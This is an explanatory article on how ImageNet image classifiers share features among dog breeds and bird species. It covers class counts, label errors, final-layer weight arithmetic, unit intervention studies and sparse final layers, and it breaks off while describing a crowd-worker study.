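# Shared features among dog breeds and bird species in ImageNet classifiers

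## What it means for two image classes to share a feature

ImageNet is a database of labelled photographs, dating from 2009, that researchers use to train and test image classifiers, which are programs that name what a photograph shows. Its categories are nouns from WordNet, an English dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree, with specific ones below general ones. By August 2014 the database held about 14 million images in 21,841 categories. Most research on ImageNet classifiers uses a smaller set of 1,000 classes from a yearly competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how this set was built. It has not changed since 2012 and contains 1,281,167 training photographs, with 732 to 1,300 per class and exactly one label per photograph.

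The organisers chose the 1,000 classes so that none is an ancestor of another in the WordNet tree. The list therefore includes Pembroke, pug and beagle but no class "dog", and robin, jay and ostrich but no class "bird". Ordinary training does not use the tree either, as *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) reports for the networks it covers. If a network represents dogs as a group, it does so because that helps to separate the 1,000 narrower labels.

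### How many dogs, how many birds

The ImageNet competition has so many dog classes because the organisers replaced 90 of its 1,000 classes with dog breeds in 2012, to test finer distinctions than "dog" against "cat". That year they also ran a separate trial task on dogs alone. An entrant's program received a photograph with a box around one dog and returned a confidence score for every breed (ImageNet, 2012). ImageNet's slides from the same year list "a large number of fine-grained classes" as one of two trends behind the competition.

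Sources differ slightly on the number of dog-breed classes. Russakovsky and colleagues give both 120 and "more than 120". The 2012 competition page gives "100+" in its task description and 120 in an announcement from May 2012. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives 118, not counting wolves, foxes and wild dogs.

The three wild dogs in the class list (dingo, dhole and African hunting dog) probably explain most of the gap between 118 and "more than 120", since adding them gives 121. Stanford Dogs, a separate collection, has 120 classes. Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues introduced it in *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*, and Russakovsky and colleagues cite it for the trial task. It appears to include the three wild dogs and omit the dalmatian, which would give 118 − 1 + 3 = 120. For domestic breeds among the thousand classes,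 118 is the better number. Subtracting the 90 newcomers leaves only about 28 that can have been there before 2012.

ImageNet has 59 bird classes. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) lists the WordNet identifiers of all 59. *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022) counts 57 because it covers only wild animals and so leaves out the classes "cock" and "hen". The organisers drew the original classes at random from WordNet in 2010, rather than adding birds as a group, and then removed obscure ones by hand. The 2012 edit added only dogs, so the birds must have been on the list by 2011.

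That history leaves the two groups rather different. The 118 dog breeds all belong to one species, while the bird classes range from hummingbird to ostrich. Only 43.9% of the 57 bird classes that Luccioni and Rolnick examined name a single species. "Jay", for instance, covers many species, though 62% of its images show the blue jay of North America.

Bird labels are also less reliable than ImageNet's official precision of 99.7%, which Russakovsky and colleagues estimated by checking 1,500 test images across all classes and finding five wrong labels. They acknowledged that a main source of the remaining errors was crowd workers who could not tell bird species apart. Luccioni and Rolnick had specialists check the validation images and found that about 7% of the bird images were mislabelled. The rate was much higher in some classes. In "goldfinch", 90% of the images are wrong, and in "crane",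 22% show herons and egrets, many of them a species of egret that has its own class. The audit did not cover the training images. If those contain similar errors, training pushes a network to treat egret features as evidence for "crane", and some of the sharing between bird classes would come from labelling errors rather than resemblance between the birds. Luccioni and Rolnick left out domestic breeds, so their error rates do not apply to the dogs.

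Researchers call image classes fine-grained when they belong to the same everyday category and look much alike, as dog breeds or kinds of wading bird do. The term has no precise definition. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) defined it by hand, grouping classes that an untrained person could reasonably confuse. Of the resulting 161 groups, the 50 that contain living things average 9.8 classes each, against 5.3 for groups of artifacts. WordNet is a poor substitute because its branches vary widely in detail. Its "dog" branch is 25 times larger than its "cat" branch, according to *BREEDS* (2020), a paper on building benchmarks from WordNet.

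People find it hard to tell similar breeds or species apart even when the animal is in clear view. In a comparison by Russakovsky and colleagues, a person practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 more, and 37% of that person's errors were confusions within fine-grained groups. Only 7% of errors were of this kind for GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 competition. So by 2014 a network had features good enough to separate many near-identical animals. Accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether it had separate features for each animal or combined a common set in different ways.

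### Units, features and the final layer

A neural network classifies an image by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the output of the previous layer. In the convolutional networks that dominated the field in the 2010s, a unit usually means a channel, which is a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image. Averaging a channel's responses over all positions gives a single number for the whole image.

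A feature is a property of the image that the network represents, such as the presence of a snout. Sometimes one unit corresponds to one feature, but often it does not. A feature may instead be a direction across many units, and a network may store more features than it has units by letting those directions overlap, which is called superposition. The distinction between units and features matters because experiments on whether classes share features mostly measure units.

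The last step is simpler than everything before it. The final layer takes the list of feature activations, f, and computes one score for each class c, the logit:

logit_c = w_c·f + b_c

Here w_c is a list of weights, one per feature, and b_c is a constant called the bias. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products. In ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, f has 2,048 entries, so with 1,000 classes the final layer has about two million weights. A feature counts towards the class if its weight is positive and against it if its weight is negative.

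To get probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total over all classes:

p_c = exp(logit_c) / Σ_k exp(logit_k)

Now take two classes, a and b, and ask how much more probable one is than the other. Both probabilities have the same denominator, which drops out of the ratio. Taking the logarithm leaves the log-odds:

log(p_a / p_b) = logit_a − logit_b = (w_a − w_b)·f + (b_a − b_b)

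The weights appear on the right only as differences, so a feature with the same weight for a and b does not affect the choice between them, however strongly it is active. It can still strongly affect the choice between either of them and a third class.

### Two corgis and a robin

The Pembroke and Cardigan Welsh corgis are neighbours in the ImageNet class list. Both are low dogs with pointed ears, but the Cardigan has a long tail and the Pembroke usually has a very short one. *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* (Park, Wang and Yu, 2025) uses the path from dog to corgi to Pembroke to make the point that attributes such as ear shape and tail length persist as the label gets more specific.

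Suppose a network has three features (snout, pointed ears and long tail) and three classes (Pembroke corgi, Cardigan corgi and robin). A photograph of a Cardigan produces activations of 2, 1 and 1, and all biases are zero. These numbers are invented and don't come from researchers' measurements of how much the internal connections for the two corgis overlap in a real network.

| Class | Snout weight | Ears weight | Tail weight | Logit | Logit with snout set to 0 | Logit with tail set to 0 |
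|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pembroke corgi | 1.5 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Cardigan corgi | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Robin | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The Pembroke's logit is 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 3, and the other two are calculated the same way. The resulting probabilities are 88% for the Cardigan, 12% for the Pembroke and less than 0.1% for the robin.

Setting the snout feature to zero lowers each corgi's logit by 3 and raises the robin's by 2. The gap between the corgis is still 2, so the Cardigan remains about 7.4 times as probable as the Pembroke. The Cardigan's lead over the robin drops from 7 to 2, so the odds in its favor fall from roughly 1,100 to 1 to 7.4 to 1. Setting the tail feature to zero instead ties the corgis at 4 but reduces the Cardigan's lead over the robin only from 7 to 6.

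A classifier uses the features that classes share to place an image in a group, then uses the features they don't share to choose a class within it. The snout, for example, separates all the dogs from the rest. Choosing the group is probably easier than choosing the class. Nakkiran and colleagues merged the bird classes into one label and 63 breeds of hunting dog into another, and a small network trained on only 10,000 of these images told the two groups apart with 95% accuracy.

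Real weights will rarely be exactly equal. If the Pembroke's snout weight were 1.2 instead of 1.5, the snout feature would still raise both corgis' scores far above the robin's, but it would also add 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 to the Cardigan's lead over the Pembroke. Two classes can therefore share a feature to varying degrees, and the same feature can separate them from other classes while also helping to distinguish them from each other.

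A class's weight on a feature is meaningful only in comparison with other classes' weights on that feature. Subtracting 1.5 from all three snout weights, for example, leaves the corgis with 0 and the robin with −2.5. Every logit falls by 3, so the differences between logits and the probabilities stay the same. But someone reading the new weights would conclude that the snout plays no part in recognising corgis. One reasonable fix is to subtract the feature's average weight over all classes from each weight. Both versions then give the same result, with the snout counting for each corgi and against the robin.

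### Three ways to say that classes share a feature

Researchers use at least three different tests for sharing, and their results are easy to mistake for one another.

The simplest test is to show the network photographs of both classes and record whether the same unit becomes active. If it does, the unit carries some signal in both cases, but the signal may not be the same property of the image. The unit may react to a snout in one photograph and to a brown cushion in another. The network may also use the signal differently for each class. A tail unit would respond to the Pembrokes that have long tails just as it does to Cardigans, but in the example above it counts against Pembroke and for Cardigan.

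A second test is whether the final layer's weights count the feature towards both classes. Because this layer only multiplies and adds, the feature's contribution to each logit is exactly its weight times its activation. If a feature is never active in photographs of a class, even a large weight adds nothing to that class's score on them. The sign of the weight also matters. The tail has large weights for both corgis but with opposite signs, so a method that considers only size would list it as shared. Hardly any of the final layer's two million weights are exactly zero after training, so nearly every feature counts a little for or against every class, and the researcher has to choose a cut-off.

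The third test is removal. The researcher sets a unit to zero, or to its average value, and checks whether the network gets worse at both classes. This is the only one of the three that intervenes on the network, and harm to both classes is good evidence that the network depends on the unit for both. The interpretation still takes care:

- Damage may be general. A unit in an early layer that detects edges will hurt corgis, robins and teapots alike, so the harm has to be larger than the harm to unrelated classes.

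- Absence of harm proves little. Another unit may carry the same information and make up for the loss. Counting errors can also hide a real effect: with the snout gone, the Cardigan in the example still comes first, at 79%, and a researcher who recorded only right and wrong answers would see no change at all.

- The cancellation argument is exact only for the features that enter the final layer. Removing a unit further back changes many later features at once, and the effects on two similar breeds need not be equal.

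A claim that two classes share a feature is strongest where all three tests agree. Most experiments apply only one or two.

### Core and spurious features

A core feature is part of the object that the class names, such as a corgi's snout or a robin's red breast. A spurious feature is something outside the object that appears alongside it in the training photographs, such as a bird feeder near small garden birds. Training reinforces both because both help predict the label. Russakovsky and colleagues saw signs of this in the best competition result for each class. Very large things such as boathouses and mosques were among the easiest to name, with 96.4% accuracy, but the hardest to locate in the picture, with 73.4%. They concluded that distinctive backgrounds were helping the classifiers.

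Peychev and colleagues use a narrower idea, attributing an error to spurious correlation when a network predicts a class that is absent from the image but often occurs with the class that is present. This criterion covers only errors. A network that recognises a hummingbird partly by its feeder relies on a spurious feature even when its answer is right, and it will keep scoring well until it is tested on images where the bird or the feeder appears alone.

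A feature can be core or spurious regardless of whether classes share it. The corgi's snout is a shared core feature, while its tail is a core feature that distinguishes the two corgi breeds. How widely breeds share a spurious feature affects which mistakes it can cause. A lawn, for example, is a spurious feature that many breeds may share. If it adds equally to every breed's score, it cancels out when the network compares breeds, so it cannot make the network mistake one breed for another. It can still make the network call a cat on the grass a dog. If only one breed uses a spurious feature, the network favours that breed over its look-alikes whenever the feature is present.

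### Three separate questions

"Do dogs and birds share features in ImageNet classifiers?" can mean three things:

1. Do breeds of dog share features with other breeds?

2. Do bird species share features with other bird species?

3. Do dogs and birds share features with each other?

An answer about shared features among dog breeds does not carry over to bird species. Dog breeds all have the same muzzle, ears and four legs in different proportions, whereas a hummingbird and an ostrich have much less in common. Before looking at any network, one would expect the dog classes to share more features than the bird classes.

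The third question is whether dogs and birds share features. Features common to both, such as an eye, would be of little use for separating the two groups, but they would help to separate animals from the 522 classes of artifacts that Peychev and colleagues count in ImageNet. A network could also do without shared features, using one set for every dog breed and a different set for every bird species. The answers to the three questions would then be yes, yes and no.

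## Units that respond to several dog breeds, and the breeds that networks confuse

A network that mistakes Pembroke corgis for Cardigan corgis far more often than for unrelated objects probably responds to the two breeds in similar ways. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017), Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues started from such errors, then looked for units whose responses followed the same pattern. They studied AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and GoogLeNet. Both networks are long out of date, but researchers still build on the method and dispute the paper's conclusions.

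### Sorting the errors

A confusion matrix is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Each cell counts the photographs of the row's class that the network assigned to the column's class, so correct predictions lie on the diagonal. For ImageNet, the table has a million cells, and the errors look like scattered dots if the classes are in no particular order.

The classes in a confusion matrix can be listed in any order, as long as rows and columns use the same one. Alsallakh and colleagues used an algorithm to place classes that the network often confused next to each other, which gathers the errors into square blocks along the diagonal. They hid the diagonal itself because the correct answers would have made the errors hard to see. Two large blocks appeared, one for natural things such as plants and animals and one for artifacts, and together they held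 more than 98% of the errors. Repeating the procedure inside each block produced smaller blocks, and this nesting is the hierarchy in the paper's title. Sorting the classes by WordNet's tree gave the same grouping, although the tree was never given to the networks.

AlexNet learned to tell animals from artifacts well before it learned to tell one breed from another. Its two main blocks were visible after a single pass through the training photographs, and subgroups began to emerge during the second. By the end of training, most of the remaining errors fell within narrow groups.

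Frequent confusion among similar breeds is only weak evidence that their classes share features. A network with separate detectors for Pembroke and Cardigan corgis, and no units in common, would still confuse the two breeds, because they look alike and each detector would respond somewhat to the other breed. Researchers have to examine the units to tell whether the classes share features.

### Scoring units by group

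For each unit, Alsallakh and colleagues averaged the response over all photographs of a class. They drew the results as a map with one row per class and one column per unit. If the rows follow the hierarchy, a unit that responds to a whole group shows up as an unbroken bright stretch. To find such units among hundreds, they gave each unit N a relevance score for a group G:

R_G(N) = Q_1/4(responses of N to images in G) / Q_3/4(responses of N to all other images)

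Q_1/4 is the lower quartile, which three quarters of the responses exceed, and Q_3/4 is the upper quartile, which one quarter exceed. If the lower quartile for dog photographs is 6 and the upper quartile for everything else is 2, the score is 3. At least three quarters of the dog photographs then produce a stronger response than at least three quarters of the others.

A unit that responded strongly to every dog and every bird could still have a high score for dogs. The 59 bird classes make up less than 7% of the classes that are not dogs, so they would all fit inside the top quarter that the denominator leaves out. A high score shows that a unit responds to most of a group, but not that it responds only to that group, so someone still has to check the unit's column in the map.

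The authors' own example shows this happening. In an early layer of GoogLeNet, they found no unit that picked out wheeled vehicles specifically. In a later layer they found several, but some of these also responded strongly to mammals. They put this down to pose, perhaps because a bus and a horse are both long bodies on supports when seen from the side. (A unit can also respond to two groups because it mixes unrelated features, a problem that sparse autoencoders are meant to address.)

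Most of the group-level features in the study concerned shape, pose or background. Among natural things, combinations of shape and pose distinguished birds, mammals and insects from one another, while background helped to identify fishes and geological formations. Colour and some textures were shared across groups. The study therefore gives qualified support to the idea that bird classes share features with one another.

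In a separate test that supports the role of pose, Alsallakh and colleagues rotated the validation photographs by 90 degrees and classified them again. Group-level accuracy, which counts an answer as right if it falls anywhere in the correct group, dropped by 39% for aquatic birds and 45% for hoofed mammals, but only 4% for invertebrates. Photographers usually show ducks and horses upright and from similar angles, but insects in every orientation. The network had apparently learned features that worked only for upright birds.

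No unit responded much more to "devices" than to other classes. Alsallakh and colleagues concluded that devices vary too much in appearance and that the network develops class-specific features for them instead. The first claim is convincing, and it suggests that classes on the same WordNet branch don't come to share features unless they also look alike. The second claim goes further than the evidence. In their own strawberry example, the four most relevant units responded to red objects, dotted objects, objects with bumps and roughly triangular natural objects, and none was specific to strawberries. A network could recognise a device in the same way, from features that it shares with classes elsewhere in the tree.

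### Telling dogs from other things, and breeds from each other

The most direct evidence that dog breeds share features comes from classification errors. AlexNet separated dogs from other classes but often confused certain breeds with each other. GoogLeNet, which has more layers, was more accurate on such similar classes.

Alsallakh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the responses of one layer at a time to see where in a network the groups become separable. Early layers already separated the broad groups almost as well as the network's final output did, but finer distinctions needed the features of deeper layers. This is consistent with the idea that features separating dogs from everything else appear in earlier layers than features separating breeds.

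They then tried to exploit this order by attaching side branches to AlexNet's convolutional layers during training. Each branch had to sort images into broad groups, three for the first layer and more for the later ones. They removed the branches afterwards, so the finished network was no larger than before. Its error rate fell from 42.6% to 34.3%, and the rate at which the right label was missing from its five best guesses fell from 19.6% to 13.0%. Training a network to learn group-level features can thus improve its accuracy on the narrow classes too, at least for a network as old as AlexNet. These figures cover all 1,000 classes, so it is unclear how much the dog classes contributed to the gain.

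*ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) disputes the claim about early layers. Based on observations with a visualisation tool, it reports that many larger modern networks do no classification in those layers and only extract basic features for later layers to use. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because a linear classifier trained on an early layer shows only that the information for separating groups is present, not that the network has begun to use it for that purpose. Such a classifier could succeed on a layer of edge and texture detectors that contains nothing like a dog feature. The paper gives no layer-by-layer accuracy figures that would settle the matter for current networks.

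The tool directly measures how much the channels that respond to two photographs overlap. For each photograph, it lists the channels that respond most strongly in a given layer. It then computes the Jaccard similarity of the two lists, which is the number of channels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If each list has 100 channels and they have 50 in common, the similarity is 50/150, or one third. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues applied this method to a late layer of InceptionV3, a successor of GoogLeNet, using ten photographs each of bison, ox, ibex, bighorn sheep and cat. The lists for bison overlapped strongly with those for ox, as did the lists for ibex with those for bighorn sheep.

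Look-alike mammals other than dogs therefore activate many of the same channels, but this overlap can be misleading. With more photographs loaded in the experiment, the bison split into two clusters, one in cold surroundings and one in warm. Two animals standing in snow may share channels because of the snow, and the same could happen with two breeds that owners tend to photograph on a sofa.

### Redrawing a dog by changing one unit

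All the measurements so far only record which units respond. In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) instead changed one unit of a classifier at a time and used a second network to redraw the picture to match. They worked on the 2,048 units that feed ResNet-50's final layer.

The second network was StyleGAN-XL, a generator that can draw realistic images of any ImageNet class. It draws each image from a list of numbers, the style code. The procedure ran as follows:

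1. The generator drew images from known style codes, 5,000 for each class, and the researchers kept to images that ResNet-50 classified correctly.

2. ResNet-50 processed each image, and they recorded the activations of its 2,048 units.

3. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the style code from the activations.

4. To examine a unit, they took the activations for one image, changed that unit's value and left the others alone. The regression turned the altered list into a new style code, from which the generator drew a new image.

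5. They gave the new image to ResNet-50 and noted how far the probability of the original class had moved.

As a check, they sent images round this loop without changing anything, and the results looked much like the originals.

The final layer's weights already show how each of these units affects each class's logit. Redrawing the image with a generator also shows the visual property that the unit stands for, but this intervention acts on the whole picture. A redrawn dog with a longer snout will usually have a different head as well, and many of ResNet-50's other units will respond to that. The test therefore shows what happens when the visual property tied to a unit changes, which is not quite the same as removing the unit.

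To measure the changes without relying on the eye, Wehrheim and colleagues trained a model to outline nine kinds of region in the images, such as the eyes, ears, snout and legs. For each one they tracked area, brightness, smoothness, elongation and angle. They then asked whether a unit altered one part of the dog or many, using a sparsity score:

s = (√k − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√k − 1)

Here x lists the changes in the k = 9 parts, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of their sizes, and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If only the ears change, ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂ is 1 and the score is (3 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 1. If all nine parts change by one unit each, ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂ is 9/3 = 3 and the score is 0.

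A few units scored high, including some that changed mainly the legs, the eyes or the ears. More often, the snout, ears and head changed together, which suggests that most units in this layer represent several properties of a dog at once.

### Five breeds compared

To test whether breeds share units, the researchers changed each of the 2,048 units in turn, using 100 generated images for each of five breeds: Chihuahua, Weimaraner, Pug, Schnauzer and Border Collie. They counted a unit as relevant to a breed if changing it shifted that breed's probability by more than 0.15 on average. Some units were relevant to only one breed, and a few were relevant to several.

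The researchers also correlated the breeds' lists of 2,048 numbers, each list recording how much every unit changed that breed's probability. The lists for Chihuahua, Weimaraner and Pug correlated strongly, so ResNet-50 seems to rely on similar units for all three. The lists for Schnauzer and Border Collie correlated only weakly with the rest.

One unit strongly affected every breed except the Border Collie. The images redrawn for this unit changed in ways that people can name, such as coat colour or snout length, and for some dogs the change altered ResNet-50's prediction. This is better evidence of a shared feature than overlapping activations, because a change tied to the unit affected the classifier's decisions about four breeds.

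That unit is not a general dog detector. By the cancellation argument, a feature with the same weight for every breed would not affect the choice between breeds. A unit tied to snout length could count against the Pug and for the Weimaraner, like the tail in the example of the two corgis.

The Border Collie result may simply reflect the researchers' use of probabilities rather than logits. Suppose a change reduces a breed's lead in logits by 2, which divides its odds by about 7.4. A dog that started at 80% falls to 35%, but one that started at 99.9% falls only to 99.3%, a drop of 0.006, far below the threshold of 0.15. If ResNet-50 was already more confident about Border Collies, they would seem unaffected by changes to single units even if the network relied on the same units for them as for other breeds. This could also explain the weak correlation, since such small changes in probability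 are largely noise.

The strong correlations call for similar caution. Some units may change the picture more than others and so harm almost any class, and the comparison included only dogs, so it cannot rule this out. The study also covers only 5 of the 118 breeds, and generated images may lack some of the variety of real photographs, as its authors acknowledge.

In a last experiment, the researchers started from an image of a Pug and adjusted all the units together until ResNet-50 classified the image as a Chihuahua, while keeping it as close to the original as they could. The ears grew steadily larger. In the change from Border Collie to Chihuahua, the head, eyes and body became lighter around the point where the classification switched. The images on either side of that point looked the same to a human observer, but the probability jumped. The classifier seems to distinguish between breeds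 partly by the size or lightness of features they share, such as the ears and head.

### Do shared features go with mistakes?

If dog breeds share most of their features, a network that misclassifies a dog should usually mistake it for another breed. Peychev and colleagues tested a similar prediction on 962 networks, using a program that sorts errors by type. They first excluded answers that had been counted as errors but were correct, for instance because the photograph contained a second object that the label ignored. Of the remaining errors on living things, up to 88% were fine-grained (the network chose a class from the same group of look-alikes), compared with at most 50% for artifacts.

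Chance cannot explain these numbers. The largest group has 31 classes, so if a network picked its wrong answers at random, at most 30 of the 999 possible ones, or 3%, would count as fine-grained. Because no group is larger than that, the 118 breeds must be spread over several groups. Mistaking a terrier for a hound may therefore not count as a fine-grained error, and the program's count could be too low as a measure of how often networks mistake one breed for another.

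When networks had the same overall accuracy, those trained on larger collections of images had a larger share of errors that were fine-grained. Peychev and colleagues suggest that better features let these networks get the broad category right on difficult images while still missing the exact class. One would expect this if the features for "dog" were partly separate from those for "Pug" and easier to learn.

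The label "fine-grained" describes the outcome of an error, whatever its cause, so a network that calls a Pembroke a Cardigan because of the carpet has still made a fine-grained error. The program is also designed to give mild explanations where possible, and it checks for look-alikes before misleading surroundings. Of 378 errors made by one large network, a panel of human experts classed 242 as fine-grained and the program classed 224, with 192 in common. They agreed much less about spurious correlations. The experts attributed 52 errors to these, and the program gave the same explanation for only 7 of the 52. The high share of look-alike errors is therefore fairly reliable, but the low share of background errors among animals may be an undercount.

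Sharing features is also different from being confused. Chihuahua, Weimaraner and Pug had the most similar profiles in the experiment with redrawn dogs, but hardly anyone would mistake a Weimaraner, a large grey hunting dog, for a Pug. A proper test would compare feature sharing with the network's confusion rates across many pairs of breeds, and five breeds give only ten pairs.

### Unusual dogs and crowded pictures

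Another way to study mistakes is to look for what the misclassified photographs have in common. For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) asked trained annotators to compare each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with three typical images of the same class. The annotators marked which of 16 factors made the image different, such as pose, background, colour or the presence of other objects. One factor, "subcategory", meant that the object was a distinct type or breed within the class.

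For each factor, the researchers computed an error ratio:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with the factor) / (1 − accuracy on all images)

A ratio of 2 means the network is wrong twice as often as usual on such images. The paper applies this ratio to the Vision Transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and relates them to each other. The network classified 84% of all images correctly, but only 76% of dog images according to the paper's appendix. Its errors on dogs were associated mainly with "multiple objects" and "subcategory".

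Youbi Idrissi and colleagues describe the second of these as "differences among dog breeds", but they define the factor as variety within a single class, and each dog class is already one breed. A tick therefore means that the dog looked like a different type from the three typical examples, not that the network confused two breeds. Annotators also ticked this factor less often for dogs than for other classes.

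The "subcategory" factor seems to explain few of the errors. For DINO, a related network that first learns from images without labels, the ratio for "subcategory" among dogs was 3.1, and two other factors tied for the highest ratio at 4.5. The ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the overall error rate, so those two factors would tie if DINO got every dog image marked with them wrong. In that case, its error rate would be about 22% on all dogs and more than two thirds on dogs marked "subcategory". But "subcategory" was the main factor for only 586 of the 50,000 validation images. If dogs had no more than their proportional share of these, fewer than 70 were dog photographs, and they would account for less than 4% of DINO's roughly 1,300 errors on dogs.

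Reliance on texture may contribute to such errors. In the study, ResNet-50 had less trouble recognising unusual subtypes of a class when it was trained on blurred images, which lack fine texture, and more trouble when its training images were cropped more heavily.

### How much of the confusion comes from wrong labels?

A mislabelled photograph can cause a network's correct prediction to be counted as an error. Mislabelling could also explain some of the "subcategory" ticks, since an annotator would naturally see a dog of another breed labelled "Pug" as a different type. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues checked the original labels against corrected ones from earlier work and found that the label errors were concentrated on the same factors as the networks' errors. They suggest that faulty labels may partly explain the networks' weakness on those factors.

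Mislabelled images could account for much of the measured error on birds. The figures for DINO contain a second tie, at 12.9, which by the same reasoning implies an error rate of about 8% on birds. Luccioni and Rolnick found that 7% of bird images were mislabelled. If DINO was marked wrong on all of them, only about one percentage point of its error would be left for real confusion between birds.

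A network surely gets credit for some of the mislabelled bird images. The "goldfinch" class contains 45 of the roughly 200 such images, and most of those show the American goldfinch, while the label refers to a species from Europe, Africa and Asia. If the training images contain the same mix-up, a network learns to call the American bird "goldfinch", and that answer counts as correct. The egrets labelled "crane" may have the opposite effect. A network that names them correctly loses a point, and the error appears in the confusion matrix as a mix-up of two wading birds.

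The mistakes are also unevenly spread. In 65% of the bird classes, fewer than 5% of images are mislabeled. Five of the 57 bird classes (8.8%) overlap with another class, so some photographs could reasonably be given either label. Looking at the photographs would help show whether a confusion between two bird classes is a sign of shared features.

That audit did not cover dogs, so the best available figure is for ImageNet as a whole. Peychev and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 5.8% of validation labels are wrong. If dog labels were wrong at that rate, they could explain at most about a quarter of a 22% error rate. Dog labels may well be worse than typical, since most people can't tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier, but the rate would have to be nearly four times as high to account for all the errors. Most of the measured confusion between breeds is therefore probably real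 rather than a result of wrong labels.

Peychev and colleagues also report that a panel of experts examined 676 apparent mistakes by leading classifiers, across all classes. In 298 cases (44%), the panel found that the network's answer was right, that the image was ambiguous or that the label was at fault. As a network improves, the labellers' mistakes account for a larger share of the confusions in its matrix, so the matrix becomes a poorer guide to which features the network shares between classes.

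## Finding shared features by thinning out the final layer

The final layer's weights are more direct evidence of shared features than a network's mistakes. But in an ordinary network almost none of these weights is zero, so if we count every feature with a nonzero weight for both classes, a corgi and a teapot share nearly all of ResNet-50's 2,048 features, just as the two corgi breeds do.

Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, refitted the final layer so that most of its weights became exactly zero. Each class then depends on a short list of features, and two classes share a feature if it appears on both lists. They wanted to make networks easier to debug, so their experiments cover ImageNet as a whole rather than just dogs or birds.

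### Why it is not enough to look at the largest weights

A researcher could instead keep the original layer and look only at the largest weights for each class. Wong and colleagues measured how much this would miss. In both the original and the thinned layer, they let each class use only the ten features with its largest weights, then only the remaining features.

| ImageNet accuracy (%) | Original layer, all features | Top ten only | Without top ten | Thinned layer, all features | Top ten only | Without top ten |
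|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| Wider network | 77.1 | 72.4 | 48.8 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 0.9 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 61.2 | 29.0 | 34.7 | 60.0 | 45.8 | 19.8 |

(Adversarial training adds small changes to the training images that are designed to mislead the network. Accuracy drops, but the features become easier to visualise.)

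Before thinning, the standard network is almost as accurate using only the features outside the top ten as it is using only the top ten. A list of each breed's ten largest weights would therefore omit much of the evidence the network uses for that breed. Thinning lowers the standard network's accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, and the top ten features then account for nearly all of the remaining accuracy. The wider network is a partial exception because its original layer already gets most of its accuracy from ten features per class.

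### The elastic net

The method for thinning the layer is a standard statistical technique called the elastic net. It chooses the weights W and biases b that minimise

(1/N) Σ_i loss(W·f_i + b, y_i) + λ [α‖W‖₁ + ½(1 − α)‖W‖₂²]

The first term measures how badly the layer fits the N training photographs. For photograph i, f_i is the list of activations and y_i is the label. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the layer gives the correct class. The second term is a penalty on the weights, where ‖W‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values and ‖W‖₂² is the sum of their squares. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between its two parts.

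Penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values makes some weights exactly zero. Reducing a weight from 0.01 to 0 lowers that sum by 0.01, just as reducing a weight from 1.01 to 1 does, so even a small weight stays nonzero only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. A penalty on squares alone would leave many tiny weights in place, because the sum of squares falls by only 0.0001 when a weight goes from 0.01 to 0, compared with 0.0201 when it goes from 1.01 to 1.

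Wong and colleagues applied the method as follows:

1. They froze the network, so that its features could not change, and recorded the activations for every training photograph.

2. They started with λ so large that every weight was zero and only the biases remained.

3. They lowered λ through 100 values, down to a thousandth of the starting value, and began each fit from the previous solution. More features entered the layer as the penalty weakened.

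4. They held back a tenth of the training photographs to measure accuracy. From the 100 layers, they kept the sparsest one whose accuracy was within 5% of the best.

The whole series took about six hours on ImageNet. The 5% limit is a choice, and a stricter limit would leave more features per class and thus more sharing. For the adversarially trained network, the layer used in one experiment kept an average of 39 of the original 2,048 features per class (2%) and had an accuracy of 57.7%.

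The penalty also determines whether a snout counts for dogs or against everything else, which the probabilities alone can't determine. The total size of a feature's weights is smallest when the median class has a weight of zero. In the example with two corgis and a robin, the original snout weights have a total size of 4 and the shifted ones (0, 0 and −2.5) have a total size of 2.5, so the elastic net would remove the snout from both corgis' lists. But most ImageNet classes are not dogs, so a general dog feature should have a positive weight for many breeds and zero weight for most other classes.

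The penalty applies to each class's weights separately, so it is no lower when two classes use the same feature. If two breeds do share a feature, it is because the feature helps to recognise both.

### Asking people what two classes have in common

Because a shared weight does not show what a feature responds to, Wong and colleagues ran a study on Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. They used a standard ResNet-50 with its original final layer and with the thinned one. For each version, they drew 1,000 random pairs of classes that shared a feature, counting a feature as shared only if its weight for both classes exceeded 5% of the maximum weight.

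Workers saw six photographs for each pair, the three from each class that activated the shared feature most strongly, with the class names above them. They answered these questions:

- Do the six images have a prominent pattern in common?

- How confident are you, from 0 to 3?

- What is the pattern, in a few words?

- For each class in turn, is the pattern part of the object or part of its surroundings?

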